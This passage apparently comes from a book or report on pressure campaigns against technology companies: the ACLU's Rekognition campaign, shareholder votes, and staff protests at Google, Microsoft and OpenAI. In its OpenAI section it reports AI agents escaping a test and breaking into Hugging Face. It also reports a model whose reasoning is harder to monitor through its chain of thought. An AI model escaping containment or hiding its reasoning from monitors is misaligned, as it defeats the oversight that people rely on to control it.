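Amazon objected to the test because the ACLU had used the software's default settings, while Amazon advises police to accept a match only if the software reports at least 99 per cent confidence. In its *Notice of 2022 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2022), Amazon pointed out that an outside group had repeated the test in 2020 and found no false matches at that level. The ACLU of Northern California said that the original test copied how the Oregon sheriff's department used the product, and that an independent expert had verified the results.

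Both results can be correct. A stricter setting produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones, so an officer looking for a suspect has a reason to relax it. Amazon's defence depends on what police do, which its advice alone doesn't show.

Support for the campaign grew quickly. By late July 2018, according to Snow, nearly 70 civil rights groups, more than 400 academics and over 150,000 members of the public had asked Amazon to stop supplying governments. Some of Amazon's employees and shareholders had asked for the same thing. In January 2019, 90 groups wrote to Amazon, Microsoft and Google demanding that they not sell face surveillance to governments. Google had recently said that it would hold back such a product until it had dealt with the dangers, and Microsoft had acknowledged the risks. The ACLU noted that Bezos had suggested waiting for society's "immune response".

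Campaigners also put pressure on the customers. By the end of 2019, cities including San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, had restricted or banned government use of facial recognition. Raji and colleagues credited coordinated campaigns, such as the ACLU's campaign for local control of police surveillance. Portland later banned some private uses as well. A city's ban applies to every supplier, so the police can't replace Amazon's software with a rival's. But it protects people only within the city, while a change of policy at Amazon would affect its customers everywhere.

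### A ban or a study

Two groups of shareholders submitted proposals about Rekognition for a vote at Amazon's annual meeting on 22 May 2019. WTVR (2019) reported that Amazon tried to keep both proposals off the ballot, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator that rules on such disputes, decided in April that the company had to allow the votes.

One proposal asked the board to stop selling facial recognition to government agencies unless independent evidence showed that the technology did not contribute to "actual or potential" violations of civil and human rights. This condition allowed sales to resume, but almost any identification technology could contribute to a potential violation, so the proposal was close to a ban in practice. The other proposal asked the board to commission and publish an independent study of the risks.

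The ban won 2.4 per cent of the vote and the study 27.5 per cent (Dastin, 2019, *Amazon facial recognition ban won just 2% of shareholder vote*). The ban received 8.3 million votes in favour and 327 million against, with 5.5 million abstentions (Digital Journal, 2019, *Amazon holds off Rekognition revolt*). The 2.4 per cent figure counts the abstentions as votes against. Bezos had a 16 per cent voting share, according to Privacy International, but his opposition can't explain such a heavy defeat.

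Shareholders kept asking for a study. PRI's *Rekognition*, an entry in an investor network's database, and its entries for later years give the results from 2020 onwards.

| Year | Request | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Stop sales to government | 2.4% |
| 2019 | Independent study | 27.5% |
| 2020 | Independent study | 31.9% |
| 2021 | Independent study | 34.33% |
| 2022 | Independent study | 40.69% |
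| 2023 | Independent study | 37.48% |

The 40.69 per cent figure therefore measures support for the study. It doesn't show that support for a ban had grown from 2.4 per cent, though readers can easily make that mistake when both figures appear without their questions.

The two 2019 votes are about as close to a controlled comparison of wording as a real campaign is likely to offer. The company, the product, the meeting and most of the voters were the same, and the milder request won eleven times as much support. Investors could vote for a study without deciding whether Amazon should give up revenue. EFG Asset Management, which supported the 2022 request, argued that shareholders and the company would both benefit from knowing how Amazon checked its customers' conduct, according to PRI. The proposed ban may also have made the study look moderate, which would be a reason to file both, but one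 pair of votes can't show whether it did.

Neither request passed, and even a majority would not have bound the board. Amazon opposed the study every time, and shareholders were still asking for it in 2023. Votes for a study measure investors' unease well, but by themselves they had no visible effect on what Amazon sold.

Amazon told shareholders in 2019 that it had not received a single report of anyone using Rekognition harmfully, and that people can also misuse laptops, phones and cameras, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon rejects calls for ban on sales of facial recognition tech* (2019). A spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that the service had helped to prevent human trafficking and reunite missing children with their families. A ban on all government sales would also stop public agencies from using it for these purposes. By 2022, Amazon was complaining that the proposal kept repeating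 "the same years-old claims" while the company had been improving its technology and safeguards.

The argument that the software has benefits is stronger than the argument that no one has reported misuse. Someone the police wrongly stop may never learn that software suggested their name, and a police department has little reason to report its own misuse to a supplier. Secrecy also made evidence harder to collect. Washington County had signed a non-disclosure agreement with Amazon and later cited it when withholding documents from the ACLU.

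### The pauses of June 2020

In late May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests against police racism spread across the United States. In June three companies announced limits on facial recognition. IBM left the market and shut down its API. Amazon stopped police use of Rekognition for one year, saying this would give Congress time to write rules. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until a federal law regulated it.

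The timing suggests that the protests were the immediate cause, since all three companies are unlikely to have reached similar decisions in the same month without them. Amazon had refused the ACLU's demand for two years while the coalition grew, researchers published embarrassing results and shareholders voted twice. None of this had produced a pause.

The protests don't explain why the companies chose to make concessions on facial recognition. Most protesters wanted changes from the police and from city governments, and a technology firm could have responded with a donation and a statement of sympathy. The campaign had already tied a particular product to racist policing and told the companies what to do about it. It had probably also reduced the business they would lose by conceding, since each new city ban removed potential customers. The protests then suddenly made refusing more damaging.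 Acting at nearly the same time may also have helped the companies, as it had helped the Nashville stores that desegregated together, because no company had to disappoint the police alone.

The campaign probably didn't influence all three decisions equally. IBM had already removed facial recognition from its public API in September 2019, so it had less to give up. Microsoft had been calling for regulation and presented its announcement as a continuation of existing policy. Amazon changed course most sharply, and the campaign had pressed it hardest.

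In 2018 the coalition asked Amazon to permanently stop providing Rekognition to all governments. Amazon paused only police use, at first for a year and later indefinitely. In 2023 the shareholders behind the study request complained that it was still unclear whether the pause covered other government agencies, according to PRI. It may therefore not cover immigration enforcement, one of the coalition's main worries.

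By 2023 Amazon's pause on police use of its facial recognition software had no end date, IBM no longer offered such software, and Microsoft still refused to sell its version to police while it waited for a federal law. Microsoft had also announced that it would remove some facial analysis features from its AI service. No law holds the companies to these policies, so they may have changed by 2026. Amazon could end its pause at any time, and a weak federal law might satisfy Microsoft's condition for selling to police.

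### A more accurate product

The campaigners objected to facial recognition because it made mistakes, especially about Black women, and because governments could use it to watch people. A company can fully resolve the first complaint while doing nothing about the second.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city's cameras film 100,000 people a day and that the police have all their faces on file. The software correctly identifies 80 per cent of them and mistakes 1 per cent for somebody else. After an audit, the supplier improves it to 98 per cent correct and 0.1 per cent mistaken. The number of people mistaken for somebody else falls from 1,000 a day to 100, which benefits anyone who might otherwise be falsely accused. But the police can now follow 98,000 people a day instead of 80,000, so a change that should please people who objected to the errors is a setback for those who objected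 to the surveillance.

Equal error rates don't guarantee equal treatment either. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation that found American police were more likely to run face recognition searches on African Americans than on other people. If the police search for members of one group at twice the rate, that group will suffer twice as many false matches per person, even when the software is equally accurate for everyone.

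The audits also tested a different task from the one that worried the ACLU. *Gender Shades* measured how often software mistook women for men, whereas police want to identify people. The two abilities are related, and in 2019 a US government laboratory tested 189 face-matching programs and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the program. This was much better evidence about policing than the gender errors were, but it was still evidence about accuracy.

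Improving accuracy can also cause harm. IBM responded to the criticism by assembling a more diverse collection of a million face images from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The photographers had licensed their pictures for reuse, but neither they nor the people pictured had agreed to take part in facial recognition research. Raji and colleagues add that labelling everyone as male or female can hurt transgender people even when the software works as intended, so a campaign that makes it more accurate may help to establish a product that should not exist.

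They conclude that an accuracy audit can justify stopping a product but not using it. This favors campaigners over companies, but it is sound, because one serious failure is enough to show that a product isn't ready, while a good score on one task is weak evidence of how the product will perform on other tasks or how customers will use it.

The ACLU's test of Amazon's face recognition on members of Congress was excellent publicity, but it made it easy for Amazon to change the subject. The ACLU wanted a moratorium but offered evidence of errors, so Amazon could reply that a higher confidence threshold would reduce them. Snow did warn that an identification could cost people their freedom "whether accurate or not". The public records from Oregon and Florida supported that point more directly, because they showed what the police were doing with the product and how few rules governed it.

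### What to ask for

The smallest demand campaigners can make is for disclosure, such as a list of government customers, the terms of sale or the error rate for each group of people. Disclosure requires little of a company, so it is hard to refuse, and the answers may support a larger demand later. In the Rekognition case, the ACLU had to get this information from local governments because Amazon did not volunteer it. However, a company can publish everything without changing its practices.

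An outside audit lets campaigners check what a company says about itself. But Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini found in *Who Audits the Auditors?* that there is little agreement on what "audit" means. A demand for one should therefore name who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor may inspect, which standard applies and who can read the result. The proposed Rekognition study fell short because Amazon's board would have commissioned it and it could have left out proprietary information. PRI's database classed the request as one for disclosure in 2021 and 2022 and as one for an audit or assessment in 2023, although the wording had hardly changed.

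Audits of a finished product can also miss how the company made it. Raji and colleagues point to tax authorities in Australia and Malaysia that examined how companies prepared their accounts as well as the figures they submitted, after which the companies paid more of their tax. For facial recognition, a similar audit would examine where the training photographs came from and what limits the company put on customers. That would need the company's cooperation, whereas *Gender Shades* needed only a customer account. But after *Actionable Auditing*, Kairos put its service behind an expensive paywall, which made the test harder to repeat.

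When the harm comes from how customers use a product, campaigners usually need a change of policy. This can preserve the useful applications, so it costs the company less than a complete withdrawal. How much it achieves depends on the details. Under Amazon's guidelines, police should have a person review each match, use the 99 per cent threshold and treat a match as only a starting point. These rules are sensible, but Amazon says that customers are responsible for ethical use. A stronger demand would put the rules into the contract, require customers to keep records of their searches and commit Amazon to cutting off customers who break the rules. It would also specify whether "police" includes immigration officers.

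Ending a product altogether is the clearest demand and often the easiest to check, because the company either still sells the product or doesn't. It also avoids arguments over thresholds and guidelines. It makes most sense when campaigners think no acceptable version of the product exists, as many opponents of face surveillance do. But it requires the largest concession from the company, it takes the product away from harmless users, and rivals may win the customers. A partial withdrawal can make checking harder. When IBM removed facial recognition from its public API in 2019, outsiders lost the means to test software that its business customers might still have been using.

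Companies sometimes end such products. Facebook stopped using facial recognition on its social network in 2021, months after a judge approved a $650 million settlement of a lawsuit that accused it of using people's faces without consent. A settlement that large is a stronger reason to drop a product than a shareholder proposal that 97 per cent of Amazon's investors did not support.

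## Pressure from employees

In June 2018 Google, facing a staff protest over Project Maven, announced that it would let its Pentagon contract lapse. Later that month a group of Amazon employees asked Jeff Bezos to stop selling Rekognition to the police, but Amazon kept selling it. The protesters at the two companies had similar skills and a similar complaint, so their value to their employers can't fully explain why only one group succeeded.

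### Why staff have leverage

A side's bargaining power depends on how much it can hurt the other by refusing to agree, and on how well it can bear the damage itself. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) applied this idea from labour economics to campaigns by AI researchers and other technology workers between 2013 and 2019. Online services need constant upkeep, so their owners can't keep selling from stock during a dispute as a manufacturer might. Replacement workers were also scarce. Estimates of the number of AI specialists ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and people with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year.

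Many of these specialists were willing to leave. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers. His paper reviews prominent cases, several of them successes, so it is a better guide to how staff can win than to how often they do.

Staff also know what a company is building before its customers do. The ACLU had to use public records to learn how police were using Rekognition, whereas Google's engineers could read about Maven on internal mailing lists. An employee who talks to a journalist can therefore start a campaign over a project that outsiders did not know about.

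In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how powerful a nearly united workforce can be. After the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, 95 per cent of employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Altman was back within five days. But these employees were defending their boss, many had shares whose value was at risk, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Staff who oppose their management over safety seldom have any of these advantages.

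### What weakens it

Belfield thought bargaining was structured in employers' favour, because few technology workers belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements, which can silence people even after they leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he had given up his shares in the company to stay free to criticise it. That May, journalists reported on the terms that had made former employees choose between the two, and OpenAI then dropped those terms.

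American unions usually have to win a majority at each company before they can bargain. Sum and colleagues explain that Google's parent company, Alphabet, has a union that any worker may join, but it represents only a minority of them and can't negotiate a contract.

Layoffs make it riskier for employees to quit and easier for companies to replace them. Sum and colleagues connect some recent layoffs, including among engineers, to companies' adoption of AI. Thaa argues in *Tech Workers Against Big Tech?* that AI threatens technology workers' bargaining power more generally. The few people who can direct the training of a leading AI model are probably still hard to replace, but most people who sign staff petitions are not among them.

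A rival may also be ready to take the work. Protesting staff then cost their employer business without preventing the use they object to, and managers can tell them so.

### What American labour law protects

Most American companies can dismiss an employee for any reason the law does not forbid. The National Labor Relations Act bars them from punishing workers, whether or not they have a union, for acting together for "mutual aid or protection". A joint complaint about pay, harassment or dangerous working conditions clearly qualifies.

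Workers who object to what customers do with a product have a much weaker claim, because they must connect their objection to their own interests as employees. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) the Supreme Court accepted that workers may campaign together on political questions that affect them, such as the minimum wage, but said that the connection can become too remote. An engineer's moral objection to a weapons contract may well be too remote.

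Employees can also lose the protection of the National Labor Relations Act because of the tactics they choose. The Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that an employer could fire workers who had occupied its plant. In 1953 it let a television company dismiss technicians who had attacked the quality of its broadcasts in leaflets that did not mention their labour dispute. The Act does not cover supervisors, so it does not protect many of the senior people who sign staff letters.

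How the Act applies to protests over contracts remains unsettled. According to the labour-law blog OnLabor, Google dismissed three employees who had opposed its work for US Customs and Border Protection, and a senior labour board official later said the company had "arguably violated" the law. Even a worker who wins such a case may wait years for reinstatement and back pay.

### Four protests at Google and Microsoft

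| Protest | Main demand | People involved | Steps taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel the drone-video contract and never build technology for war | 3,000 to 4,000 signatories | Open letter, about a dozen resignations | Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles |
| Google walkout, November 2018 | End forced arbitration and change how Google handled harassment and pay | About 20,000 | One-day walkout | Google ended forced arbitration for employees but refused other demands |
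| Google, Project Nimbus, 2024 | Drop a cloud contract with Israel | Dozens at the sit-ins | Occupation of two offices | About 50 dismissals and no change to the contract |
| Microsoft, 2025 | End all work for the Israeli military | Dozens at the largest protests | Petition, interrupted events, encampment, sit-in | Microsoft cut some services to one unit and dismissed several protesters |

#### Project Maven

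Google's part in Maven became public in March 2018, and Belfield reports that 3,000 employees had signed an open letter against it by April. The total later reached about 4,000, and a dozen employees resigned, according to Clubic's *Google face à une fronde interne sur l’usage militaire de son IA* (2026). Alphabet had about 85,000 employees at the time, so roughly one in twenty signed.

In June Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles, promising not to build weapons or surveillance that violated international norms. This was less than the staff had asked for, because Google finished the work it had agreed to do and its principles allowed other military contracts. In October it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying that the work might conflict with its principles and that it lacked some of the necessary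 security certifications.

Conceding on Maven cost Google little. The company had told its staff that the contract was worth only about $9 million, and a few dozen resignations among its AI specialists could have cost as much. However, leaked emails showed that managers hoped for much more business to follow.

Belfield described the staff as a "veto player", someone who must agree before a change can happen, because the Pentagon and Google's managers couldn't work together on military AI if enough employees refused. But the veto covered only Google, and Palantir, a data-analysis company with close ties to the military, took over the Maven work. The Pentagon still got its software, though the protest kept Google's engineers out of the project for some years and may have delayed it.

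Google staff had won on one contract but still had no say over the next project. In August 2018 they learned that Google was developing Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and had to organise another letter. Two anonymous employees complained that fighting each project separately was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Google told the US Senate in 2019 that it had ended Dragonfly.

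#### The walkout

On 1 November 2018 about 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out. *The New York Times* had reported a week earlier that Google had given a senior executive, Andy Rubin, a $90 million exit package after finding a sexual misconduct allegation against him credible. Rubin denied the allegation. The organisers demanded equal pay, a public report on harassment, a safe way to report it anonymously and an employee representative on the board. They also demanded an end to forced arbitration, in which an employment contract sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

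Google made arbitration optional for sexual harassment and assault claims within a week, and in February 2019 it extended the change to all its employees' disputes with the company. It did not put an employee on the board or require the agencies that supplied its contract workers to change their own terms.

Given the timing, the walkout probably caused Google to drop forced arbitration for harassment claims. The demand was also fairly easy to grant, as Microsoft and Uber had already made the same change, and several other technology firms followed Google within days. In 2022 Congress gave people the right to take sexual harassment and assault claims to court even if their contracts require arbitration, so for those claims employees no longer depend on Google's policy.

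The walkout concerned working conditions, so the law protected it much more clearly than the Maven letter. But two of its organisers, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, said in 2019 that managers had retaliated by changing their jobs. Google denied this. Both organisers left the company that year.

#### Project Nimbus

In 2021, Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract, known as Project Nimbus, to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Staff at both companies objected, first in an anonymous open letter, that the Israeli military might use the technology against Palestinians, but Google kept the contract.

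On 16 April 2024 protesters occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, including the office of the head of its cloud business. Police arrested nine people that evening. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and more the following week, and the protest group, No Tech for Apartheid, put the total at about 50. The group said that some of them were only bystanders. Google said it had confirmed that everyone it dismissed took part in disruptive activity. It also said that Nimbus was not aimed at weapons or intelligence work.

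Google had much more to lose than in 2018. Nimbus was a large, long contract with a government that would have objected to a withdrawal, and abandoning it might have worried other government customers. The protesters were also too few to threaten the company's operations, and by occupying offices they gave Google a reason to fire them that was unrelated to their opinions.

A small protest is also riskier for each person in it. Suppose a company is willing to dismiss 50 protesters and picks them at random. In a walkout of 20,000 people, each has a 1 in 400 chance of losing their job. In a sit-in of 100, the chance is 1 in 2. Workers who expect few others to join therefore have good reason to stay away, which keeps the protest small.

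#### Microsoft and Unit 8200

No Azure for Apartheid, a group named after Microsoft's cloud service, began demanding in 2024 that the company end its work for the Israeli military. Its members interrupted Microsoft's fiftieth-anniversary celebration in April 2025, and Microsoft dismissed one of them. In May the company said that its reviews had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers.

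On 6 August *The Guardian* and two Israeli news outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. Microsoft ordered a new review. Protesters camped at its headquarters and then occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith, and the company fired more of them. Meanwhile, some shareholders were asking Microsoft for a report on how it checked customers' respect for human rights.

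On 25 September Smith told staff that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Most of Microsoft's other work for the military continued. *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 had already moved the data and planned to store it with Amazon.

The press reports probably contributed most to this decision. Microsoft made it within two months of the reports, after more than a year of protest had not brought it about, and Smith credited the journalists with information that the company could not see because of its customer privacy commitments. The protests may still have helped by making Microsoft's Israeli contracts a public issue, so that new evidence got immediate attention. Microsoft could also make a narrow concession by presenting the cut as enforcement of its existing ban on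 using its services for mass surveillance of civilians, rather than as taking a side in the war.

### Google's return to military work

Google deleted its weapons pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, cited global competition for leadership in AI. Clubic reports that by March 2026 the Pentagon was offering Google's Gemini models to three million personnel on its unclassified networks.

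On 27 April 2026, about 600 Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. News Ghana's *Hundreds of Google Staff Demand CEO Block Pentagon's Classified AI Access* reported that roughly two-fifths came from DeepMind and about twenty were directors and vice-presidents. Google had reportedly proposed contract terms against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human control. The signatories thought these terms were unenforceable because classified networks are cut off from the internet and Google could not see how the military used its models. In the letter, quoted in Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026), they wrote that the only way to be sure was "to reject any classified workloads".

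Four days later, the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements covering AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

Alphabet had grown to about 190,000 employees, so the signatories were about 0.3 per cent of its staff, compared with nearly 5 per cent for the Maven letter. A third of the signatories asked to remain anonymous for fear of reprisals. Refusing the Pentagon had also become riskier. Earlier that year, the AI developer Anthropic had turned down a contract term allowing "all lawful uses" of its models, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk and excluded it. Because seven other suppliers were signing, Google's managers could also argue that a refusal would change little.

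Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, saw signs that AI companies were doing more military work with less resistance from staff, though this was a position paper that relied on non-academic reports. The fall in signatures on the 2026 letter is consistent with this. Fear may explain part of the fall, and some employees may have changed their minds about military work since 2018.

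Several opponents then left. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes trying to stop the deal from the inside while senior managers insisted that Google would not give in. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director resigned in June over the military contracts. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who had signed the April letter, resigned in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). A public resignation brings press attention and can embarrass a company, but it also removes an internal critic. A few departures spread over months do very little harm to a firm of Google's size.

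### What researchers have found about staff protest

*The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021), by Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan, examines a decade of worker protests over AI and distinguishes three grounds on which workers claimed a say. Some workers are subject to a system themselves, as warehouse staff are when software sets their pace. Others claim control over the product of their labour, as the Maven engineers did. A third group knows from close experience how a system behaves and where it fails. The paper also divides the handling of a harm into identifying it, deciding what to do and responding, and argues that workers turn to collective action when they disagree with how their employer handles these steps.

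Employers tend to accept that their staff are knowledgeable but deny that they should make decisions. For example, Google's managers could agree that its engineers understood Gemini's weaknesses and still hold that management should decide on military contracts.

Protest over ethics also seems to lead to protest over jobs. In *Unlikely Organizers*, Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) compiled data on activism by software engineers, product managers, designers and other technology professionals. Using regression analysis, they found that social activism at a company made labour activism there more likely six months to a year later. They suggest that professionals first act because they want their work to benefit society. Taking part builds solidarity among them and brings them into conflict with management, and some then protest over their own pay, job security and other working conditions.

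The order of events supports this explanation. Still, some companies may simply have more discontented staff or worse managers, and would have had both kinds of protest anyway. The finding gives companies another reason not to refuse, because a dispute over one contract may leave behind a network of employees who know how to organise. But it could also encourage managers to break up such networks early.

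For *Weaving Privacy and Power* (2022), Kapoor, Sun and colleagues interviewed 29 American technology workers who had organised collective action at workplaces without a union. Retaliation by employers was among the most common risks the workers described, along with conflict between colleagues, burnout and leaks to management. To keep plans from managers, they avoided company-owned tools and limited who could see documents. These precautions also made it harder for other employees to find and join the groups.

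Most of the people Kapoor and colleagues interviewed were full-time staff. Sum and colleagues interviewed people from 28 workplaces, recruited partly through an activists' online forum and an organising conference. Both studies sampled people who did organise, so they can't measure how many others were too frightened to start.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Some employers support their staff's campaigns. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it, according to Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The signatories addressed their request to the government, and granting it would have required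 no immediate sacrifice from their employers.

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three researchers on OpenAI's safety staff, wanted something from the company itself. That summer a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

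Much of what investigators know about the break-in comes from the agents' chains of thought, the notes that a model writes as it reasons. But OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor Astra this way, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*. The three researchers wanted AI companies to agree not to build models that people can't monitor.

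On 1 September the news site The Information published a story about Astra's design, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

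OpenAI said the safety team members it dismissed had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics. A spokeswoman said Signal was not an approved channel, though its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

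The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Korbak said managers told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni said they told him he had talked too much to outside safety groups. He also said OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Wang said the only reason she heard was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, she still had access from earlier recruiting work, had asked the company to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes. None of the three received a written explanation.

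Some facts favour OpenAI. An AI company has good reason to protect its designs, and it can't easily check what staff told an outsider if the messages have disappeared. OpenAI had also tolerated open criticism. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a public post from before Korbak's dismissal, in which he said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so. Other facts favour the researchers. They had been pressing the company on the same sensitive issue, yet it gave them different reasons for their dismissal. OpenAI also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the email account, which leaves it unclear what she did wrong. Without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation, outsiders can't tell which account is right.

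Understanding AI points out that a company that had punished people for raising concerns would have strong reasons to deny it, so a denial from OpenAI does little to reassure its remaining staff. Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. The dismissals can cause this fear even if OpenAI's account is true, because staff don't know exactly what conduct the three were dismissed for.

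Accusations of leaking are also hard for dissenting staff to guard against. In 2024 OpenAI reportedly dismissed two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, and Netflix gave a similar reason when it dismissed an employee who had helped organise a walkout. Any of these accusations may be true, but people who raise concerns about a secret product have to discuss the product with somebody, and the private channels that the organisers in Kapoor and colleagues' study used to avoid retaliation can look like concealment to someone investigating a leak.

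Legal protection for whistleblowers depends heavily on whom they tell. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids developers of frontier models, the most capable at the time, from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to state or federal officials or to their own managers. It doesn't give the same protection to staff who talk to an outside evaluator such as METR.

The dismissals brought political attention. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The lawmakers also cited a report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives had replied that testing had to move fast so the models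 could ship on time.

Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on what staff may tell auditors. Anthropic had partly done this when it gave METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees. It told its own staff to share information with them, except in certain categories such as the design of its models. A rule like that protects the secrets OpenAI was worried about and lets employees know before a conversation whether they could lose their jobs over it.

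## Pressure from shareholders

Unlike employees, shareholders can challenge a company's contracts without risking dismissal. Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the US stock market, lets people with quite small holdings put a proposal to a vote of all shareholders, mostly at the company's expense. Shareholders used it to bring the yearly votes on Amazon's Rekognition software and the more recent votes on AI. In September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the rule.

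### From filing to vote

Most shareholders don't attend annual meetings but vote by proxy, authorising somebody else to cast their votes as they instruct. The company sends them a proxy statement explaining what is on the ballot, and a voting card. In 1942 the SEC began requiring companies to include shareholders' own proposals in these papers because it thought that leaving them out would mislead the other shareholders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026). The rule applies to companies listed on a national exchange and to some others above a certain size, so campaigners can't use it against most privately owned AI developers.

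The SEC's rule, *Shareholder proposals*, requires a sponsor to have held at least $2,000 of the company's voting shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. Shareholders can't pool their holdings to qualify, and each may submit only one proposal per meeting. The proposal and its supporting argument together can't exceed 500 words. Under the rule, a proposal must usually arrive at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, dated its 2026 statement 16 April, so proposals for its 2027 meeting are due around 17 December 2026.

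The company may then try to keep the proposal off the ballot. The rule gives thirteen grounds for doing so, and some are uncontroversial, such as a personal grievance or a request that would break the law. Campaigners more often have to worry about the exclusion for "ordinary business operations", since almost anything a technology firm sells could fall under it. A company can also leave out a request that it has already substantially carried out, or one about a very small part of its business that isn't otherwise significant to the company. Under state law shareholders generally can't order a board to act, so sponsors phrase their proposals as requests.

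These exclusions have long limited which social questions shareholders can vote on. In the early 1950s, a shareholder asked the Greyhound bus company to consider ending segregated seating in the South. SEC staff let Greyhound leave the proposal out, and the SEC then excluded proposals for general political, racial or social causes. During the Vietnam War, a medical group asked Dow Chemical to stop making napalm. SEC staff again sided with the company, but in 1970 a federal appeals court questioned that decision. The SEC later began accepting many proposals about a company's ordinary business if they raised a significant social issue.

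Sponsors must offer to meet the company between 10 and 30 days after filing. Many proposals end in those talks, with the company agreeing to publish some figures or start a review and the sponsor withdrawing the proposal. This is often better for a campaigner than a vote, because the company has promised something and a vote would not be binding. However, the terms may be vague, and nobody learns how many other shareholders would have supported the request.

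If the proposal goes to a vote, the company prints it with an opposing argument of its own. The sponsor or a representative must present the proposal at the meeting. If neither attends and they have no good reason, the company can refuse that sponsor's proposals for two years.

A company may refuse a shareholder proposal on substantially the same subject as an earlier one if the last vote was within three years and support fell below a threshold. The threshold is 5 per cent if shareholders have voted on the subject once in the past five years, 15 per cent if twice, and 25 per cent if three or more times.

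### Why a losing vote can still matter

Even a majority vote for a shareholder proposal only advises the board, so its influence comes from showing what investors think and from what they may do next. A company's largest investors are mostly fund managers, who also vote on its directors, its executives' pay and any merger it proposes. If 35 per cent of votes support a proposal, some of those managers have probably sided against the board, which may want their support in other votes. The sponsor can also file the proposal again the next year, forcing the company to publish another defence.

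Boards pay attention to large investors. Meta reported in its *Proxy Statement* (2026) that it had met more than 50 shareholders, who together owned about 40 per cent of its shares, and that AI and young people's safety were among the main topics. Proxy advisers, which advise funds how to vote, may also oppose directors who ignore a proposal that won a majority.

A shareholder proposal that gets very little support helps the company. When 97 per cent of votes go against it, the board can fairly say that shareholders considered the idea and rejected it, and the sponsor may be unable to raise it again for three years.

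Recent policy has made investors more cautious. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026), a review of that year's votes, describes a February 2025 SEC interpretation that casts doubt on whether a large fund can press managers for changes and still use the simpler disclosure form for passive investors. In response, many funds changed how they talk to companies. In December 2025, an executive order directed the SEC to re-examine its rules on proxy advisers.

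### Counting votes when a founder has the majority

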